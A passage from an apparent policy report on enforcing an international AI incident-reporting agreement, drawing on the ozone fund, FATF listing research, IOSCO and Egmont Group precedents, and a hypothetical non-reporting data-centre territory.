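Weak governments are the most likely to miss deadlines, so a fund that stops payment after every failure would cut off the states that need it most. Their neighbours would suffer too, because nobody in those states would be left to send or answer warnings. Without any conditions, however, donors might pay for an office that never operates.

The ozone scheme's order of responses seems right for most AI cases. A member that fails to send its quarterly return should first get a visit and a plan with dates. If the fund suspects that officials are taking the money, it could also pay suppliers directly. The fund should end help to the authority itself only when the government refuses to let the authority work, since the money then achieves nothing. The board's decision to keep medical aid going to North Korea is a useful precedent for protecting parts of a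 programme whose loss would mainly hurt other people.

### What donors get in return

Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. This is fairly strong evidence that donors use aid to seek influence. In AI, a donor might also want a recipient to buy its companies' products or treat those companies leniently after an incident. An American expert who works in a foreign incident authority has an obvious conflict of interest if the AI agent under investigation is American.

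The rules of the ozone fund limit such influence. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, which reproduces the protocol's text, donors and recipients have balanced representation on the committee that runs the Fund. If members can't reach consensus on a decision about the Fund, it needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. The Fund can spend money on a country only with that country's agreement. According to TEAP, no donor may provide more than 22% of the contributions.

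These rules divide power over how the Fund spends its money, but donors still have great influence over how much it has to spend. An AI fund could copy these rules and also bar experts from cases that involve companies from their own country. It could recruit more experts from countries that have recently built an authority, as the tax inspectors' programme now does. Its basic package should include nothing that a single government can withdraw.

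## Detecting and pressing jurisdictions that do not cooperate

Some governments will accept funding for an incident authority and still send no reports. The other members then have to show that the government is withholding information, give it a chance to explain, and impose consequences for its silence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, has done this for longer than most organizations. It publishes the names of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks may then be warier of doing business there.

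### How silence comes to light

A country that sends no incident reports may have had no incidents. The lack of reports is stronger evidence of withholding when the other members would expect many. Suppose countries with similar AI industries average six incidents a year, and the incidents are independent of each other. The chance of a year without any is then e^−6, or about 0.25%, so the other members have good reason to ask such a country why it reported none. A country that averages one incident every two years has a 61% chance of a year without any, so a lack of reports from it is almost no evidence of withholding.

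Stronger evidence has to come from outside the government. Press reports are usually the fastest source, but they are more likely to cover countries with a free press and harms that people can see. Company disclosures are better evidence that a government stayed silent about a particular incident. Members could, for example, compare the notices OpenAI sent to organisations around the world with the warnings the American government had sent. The OECD's incident monitor would let officials make this comparison for many companies at once, but it has the same gaps as the news stories it collects.

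Complaints from partners are the most useful evidence that a country is not cooperating, because each one records a specific request that went unanswered. Before the Global Forum on tax transparency reviews a country, it asks that country's partners what they requested, how long the answer took and whether it was complete. An AI secretariat could log the same information all year. If one country has left 9 of 12 requests unanswered for three months, while its neighbours answer nearly everything the same partners send them, poorly written requests are probably not the reason. The secretariat should still show the log to the government before publishing it, because the requests may have gone to the wrong address.

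### How a country gets on and off FATF's lists

FATF members review each other against a common standard of 40 recommendations on laws, banks, police and cooperation with other countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the process. A small team of legal, police and financial experts visits the country under review and rates its rules on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The team also rates how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, from low to high. Other governments debate the team's draft, and the country can argue for better ratings. The evaluation often takes more than a year.

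A country that does badly in its evaluation has one year to correct its main failings. If it doesn't, FATF draws up an action plan with it. A government that commits to the plan goes on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". One that refuses goes on the black list. FATF then asks its members to check business with that country more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as stopping its banks from opening branches in their countries. Staying out of FATF's network or blocking publication of an evaluation can also put a country into this process.

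To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and pass an inspection visit. Algeria and Namibia left in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) reports that Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina were added to the list at that month's meeting, and that the grey list then had 22 jurisdictions and the black list had three: North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

FATF had no such lists at first. *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that in 1991 its members could not agree even on a "white list" of countries with good controls. In June 2000, after a review of only four months, FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", and it added eight more in 2001. The 23 included Nauru and the Cook Islands, but also Israel and Russia. FATF called for countermeasures against three of them: Nauru, Ukraine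 and Myanmar. The World Bank and the IMF strongly criticised the process, and FATF dropped it after removing Myanmar, the last country on the list, in October 2006.

From 2007, FATF chose countries mainly on the results of regular evaluations. This made the system fairer because FATF's own members undergo the same evaluations, so a listed government could no longer complain that it had been judged by a different test. In 2010, FATF adopted the present pair of lists.

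### What listing does to money and laws

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that FATF's lists work through markets. FATF's recommendations are not binding and the grey list forbids nothing, but banks use it to judge risk. Morse said in a talk at the UCLA International Institute that listed countries face payment delays and higher costs as a result. She finds in the paper that listing led banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws criminalizing terrorist financing.

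Other researchers disagree about the financial effect. Kida and Paetzold found a broader effect than Morse did. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, report a smaller effect than Kida and Paetzold did. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, found no general effect, and Case-Ruchala and Nance found none when they reanalysed Morse's data.

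| Study | Data | Method | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | Quarterly bank data, 2010–2015; 10 listed countries and 39 never listed | Regression with controls | Bank inflows about 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows, 2000–2017; 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed | Regression with controls chosen by machine learning | Inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
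| Balakina and colleagues | Annual bank data, 1996–2014; 126 countries, 29 of them listed | Regression with controls | No significant effect |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Morse's data, with all 47 listed countries | Regression without controls | No significant effect |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank, capital and currency data | Machine learning, and a comparison just before and after publication | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

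Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing on capital inflows from the effects of other factors, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating. They started with 37 such variables, and variants and combinations of these brought the total to 2,842. They then used lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so reduces the weak ones to zero. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and once to predict listing, then put all the variables selected in the two runs into an ordinary regression.

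The 7.6% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, it means about $1.9 billion less capital flowing in each quarter. The estimate covers three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and falls to 4.8% when only one quarter on each side is counted. Inflows tended to recover afterwards. Some of the missing money seems to have moved into informal channels, though not enough to explain the whole fall.

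The estimate looks too high. Kida and Paetzold note that it is close to the middle of the range of quarterly falls in the countries hit by the Asian financial crisis in 1997 and 1998. A warning about a country's bank supervision could hardly do that much damage on average. Listings also make up only about 0.7% of their observations, so a few countries in trouble for other reasons could influence the result.

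The working paper *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2016) tests whether listing drives money away, a "stigma effect", or attracts customers who want secrecy, a "stigma paradox". Its main regression estimates that foreign banks' claims on a country grew 22 percentage points faster in years when the country was on the list. But missing data left only 396 observations, and given the reported standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from 16 points slower to 60 points faster. That range does not exclude a fall as large as Morse's. A separate test on bank inflows, with 1,448 observations and fewer controls, is stronger evidence against a large fall, because its results are compatible with a fall of only about 8% at most.

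Case-Ruchala and Nance explain more directly why Morse's result may not hold everywhere. Her regression dropped every observation missing a value for any control variable, which cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656 and the listed countries from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance ran the regression without controls, the effect remained in that smaller sample but disappeared when they included all 47 listed countries. They warn that a regression without controls shows only an association. Their results therefore show that Morse's finding depends on the sample, but they don't show that listing is harmless.

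The studies also measure flows over different periods. In yearly data, a sharp fall and a quick recovery can cancel out. Banks may also react during the evaluation, months before FATF publishes anything. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore compared flows just before and just after publication and found a drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned.

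Listing most likely costs an open emerging economy about one to three percent of quarterly GDP in lost inflows, and costs many other countries little. Morse's finding about laws may hold even where inflows did not fall, because a finance minister who expects banks to leave will change the law even if they would have stayed. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic harm to press governments for reform, and how governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. None of this shows that criminals launder less money, as Lagarda and Verastegui say of their own results.

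### Pressure inside a club

IOSCO pressed its own members to sign its securities memorandum. A resolution promised technical assistance and political support to members that had not signed, followed by a public watch list of those that still had not signed by 1 January 2013, according to IOSCO. By September 2013, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed, Markets Media reported. Global Custodian counted 23 that had formally promised to seek the legal changes they needed.

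IOSCO then announced a timetable of penalties, which DerivSource lists:

| From | What a member that had not signed would lose |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | The right to nominate candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | Any leadership posts it already held |
| 30 June 2014 | Its place on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | Its vote |

These penalties do not harm a country's economy, but they matter to the officials who decide whether to ask for a new law. IOSCO also suggested that members take precautions with firms linked to countries outside the memorandum. Hong Kong already applied such a precaution to overseas companies seeking a stock market listing there, according to Investment Executive. More than 30 regulators have signed the memorandum since then, but assistance was provided at the same time as pressure, so it is impossible to say how many signed because of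 the penalties.

The tax Global Forum rates jurisdictions and leaves penalties to others. In November 2013 it published its first overall ratings and judged four jurisdictions non-compliant: Luxembourg, Cyprus, the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands. All four had better ratings within two years. The EU now uses the Forum's ratings for its own list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, first published in December 2017. A country outside the EU generally needs a rating of at least "largely compliant" to stay off that list. Countries that promise reforms by a deadline can go on a second list instead. EU governments have agreed to apply at least one tax measure against countries on the main list, such as refusing to let companies deduct payments made there.

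The Egmont Group, a network of the national agencies that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, can suspend a member. In July 2017 it suspended Nigeria's agency because it doubted the agency's independence from the anti-corruption commission that housed it. The suspension excluded the agency from all Egmont events, according to the announcement quoted by Adigun. The News Nigeria (2017) reported that members were also worried about leaks of shared intelligence to the Nigerian press. TheCable's *Buhari’s anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* reported that Nigeria faced expulsion if it did not act by January 2018, and that expulsion would end its access to other members' intelligence and make it harder to recover stolen money abroad.

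The Egmont Group did not expel Nigeria in January. Nigeria's parliament passed a law giving the agency a separate legal basis. A legislator told Realnews Magazine's *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018) that parliament had introduced the bill in response to the suspension. In September 2018, an Egmont team made an unscheduled visit to the agency. The Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2018) says the new law had dealt with the group's concerns. Nigeria was soon back on the group's secure network, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria back as an active member of Egmont Group*. The *Co-Chairs’ Statement* also says the group had decided to suspend El Salvador.

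Nigeria's case shows the link between pressure and a change in law more clearly than the statistical studies can. Its government was trying to recover stolen money from abroad, so it needed what the group could withhold. Suspension would have achieved much less against a government that was content to receive nothing. Other members also get less information from a suspended country while the dispute lasts.

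### Who gets listed and who pays

Critics complain that small and poor states are listed while powerful ones are not. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 12 African countries on FATF's lists in 2025 and only three jurisdictions from the global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. In 2016 FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on four of the 40 recommendations, including one on who owns companies, but FATF did not list it. The EU has listed American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands but never the United States itself, although the country does not take part in the main standard for exchanging bank data. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) cites field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers properly, with wealthy countries among the worst.

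In FATF's defense, a country does not have to be small and poor to get a bad rating. Russia and Israel were on FATF's first list, Turkey and South Africa were on later ones, and the Global Forum gave its lowest rating to Luxembourg, one of the richest countries in the world. But these cases don't address the complaint about the United States, and no large Western economy has ever been on either of FATF's lists.

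Another criticism is that governments change their laws and little else. Nershi reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime, yet banks still routinely break the rules. FATF had noticed the problem by 2013, when it began to rate how well each system works in practice. Kida and Paetzold note that countries that had left FATF's list by passing laws could return to it for failing to apply them. Ethiopia, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago had all left by 2014 and were back by the end of 2017. Rating practice is therefore a reasonable response to governments that pass laws without applying them, though it makes reviews slower and more dependent on the reviewers' judgement.

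The most serious objection is that listing takes finance from countries that can least afford to lose it. Al Jarani argues that developing countries can't spare the resources to carry out FATF's rules but can't ignore them either, because they fear the black list. The partial recovery that Lagarda and Verastegui found adds to the harm, since a country may still receive less finance after it has fixed the problem. FATF answered this objection well, but only in October 2024, 24 years after its first list, when it decided to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave the least developed countries out of the listing process unless they pose a significant risk.

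### A sequence for AI

An AI agreement could use the same stages, with shorter deadlines and duties that outsiders can test.

| Stage | How it could work for AI |
|---|---|
| Common standard | A short list of duties: staff a contact point, send warnings, answer requests, file compute data |
| Peer review | Officials from three other members read the laws, send unannounced test messages and check how the country handled real requests |
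| Rating | One grade for the law and one for practice, for each duty |
| Time to correct | Three months to staff a contact point, a year to pass a law |
| Public listing | The country's name, the duty it has failed and what it must do to come off |
| Countermeasures | Loss of other members' incident files, then limits on chip exports |
| Removal | Two correct quarterly returns and a visit |

Test messages would make AI reviews cheaper and more objective than FATF's. A reviewer can send a fictitious warning at 3 am on a Sunday and measure how long the contact point takes to acknowledge it. Judging whether a government hides incidents is much harder, and reviewers would have to rely on the outside evidence described earlier. Governments will worry about reviewers from countries with competing AI companies, so reviewers should see the authority's procedures and its log of requests, but not the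 developers' files.

The response should depend on why the rating is low. A country that lacks staff or laws should get assistance and a longer deadline. Its action plan can stay private, because publicity would frighten investors and wouldn't help the country hire staff. If the country accepts help but its practice doesn't improve, reviewers should check whether ministers are stopping officials from sending information.

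Listing suits a jurisdiction that is able to share information but makes money by not doing so. Its government is already weighing that income against its reputation, and being listed increases the harm to its reputation. The announcement should include a schedule of penalties, as IOSCO's did, so that officials who favour joining can show their colleagues which penalties will follow if they delay.

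Listing a government that rejects the agreement itself would probably do harm, because the government may win support at home by defying the list. Members should keep sending it urgent warnings and rely on narrower deals and their own defences. They can still publish how many of their requests it has not answered, as long as they publish the same figure for every country, including themselves.

### Why a list needs a market

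A public list hurts a country only if others can take something away from it. Banks in New York can refuse payments from a listed country that has no other good way to obtain dollars, and they lose little by doing so. Listing has less effect on a country with few financial ties left to cut. Iran and North Korea have been on FATF's black list for well over a decade, and neither has done what FATF asked.

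An AI list would need companies to act on it as those banks did. Chip makers could delay orders, lenders could charge more for a new data centre, and corporate customers could move their computing elsewhere. None of these companies has to consult such a list now, whereas the banks had a legal duty to judge the risk of their customers' countries. Members would have to create a similar duty, for instance by requiring chip exporters to check the list before each sale, because otherwise the list would mostly just generate press coverage.

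These pressures might work on a country that imports its chips and hosts foreign customers. They would fail against the United States, which has most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers and whose companies design the chips. Businesses abroad would not give up the leading models because the United States had missed a reporting deadline, and it could retaliate with tariffs or limits on chip exports. China would also be hard to pressure, because it has a huge domestic market and American export controls leave members little more to withhold.

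FATF decides by consensus, and a powerful country can also keep itself off the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but by June 2026 it had not put Russia on either of its lists, although Ukraine had repeatedly asked it to add Russia to the black list. Russia had been on the 2000 list, when it was weaker and wanted to join FATF, so power seems to matter more here than the quality of a country's controls.

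Leaving the leading powers off an AI list would make it look like a tool for disciplining small states. Listing them without imposing countermeasures would be worse, because every other government would learn that members don't carry out their threats. A more honest approach would be to review every country and publish all the ratings, but threaten countermeasures only where members are able and willing to impose them. Even without a threat, a rating could have some effect inside a democracy, where legislators and companies can use it to argue for a reporting law, much as businesses have used the grey list.

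### A data-centre host that refuses

A hypothetical small territory has data centres with 20,000 H100-type chips. At 40% utilisation, they could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. The territory has agreed to file quarterly data on large customers, but its returns are blank. Exporters' records show that the chips arrived, and three members have asked who rents them but received no reply.

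The secretariat sends the territory this evidence and offers it staff and software. The territory accepts, and six months later its new office has answered every test message but still reports no customers. Reviewers rate its law as good but its practice as poor, and conclude that it has the means to comply. The members give it a year to correct its practice.

All the figures in this example are invented. The territory's government earns $50 million a year from the data centres, including $20 million from customers who value the secrecy. If it reports, those customers will leave. If it refuses and members list it, it will lose $10 million, a third of its income from ordinary customers, but the publicity will bring in $2 million from people with something to hide, as in the stigma paradox. If members then ban chip exports to the territory, its equipment will age and it will lose a further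 $15 million a year.

| Situation | Yearly income if it reports | Yearly income if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Before listing | $30 million | $50 million |
| After listing | $30 million | $42 million |
| After listing and a chip ban | $30 million | $27 million |
| The same, but another supplier makes up half the loss from the ban | $30 million | $34.5 million |

Listing alone does not persuade the territory to report, because it still earns $12 million more by refusing. The chip ban makes reporting the better choice. The territory may agree to report as soon as it is listed, but on these figures only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 80%. Members who have made exceptions before would find it hard to convince the territory of that.

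By this point the procedure has taken about 18 months, long enough for dozens of two-week training runs. Members therefore need measures that take effect as soon as a jurisdiction files its first blank return. Each member can require its own developers to declare any large amount of computing they rent in that jurisdiction. This would identify customers based in member countries within weeks, but not those based elsewhere.

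If the territory starts to report, it should come off the list after two quarterly reports that match the exporters' records and a visit to the sites. Members should lift the chip ban the same day and tell exporters and lenders why. Private companies may be slow to return, as banks were after FATF removed countries from its list, and if the territory gained nothing from complying, others would have less reason to comply.

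If another supplier replaces enough of the chips, the territory will keep refusing, and a longer ban will mostly help that supplier. Members could then forbid their own companies to rent computing there, which would take away more of the territory's ordinary customers. Those customers still bring in $20 million a year after the listing, and losing about a quarter of that income would be enough to make reporting the better choice again.
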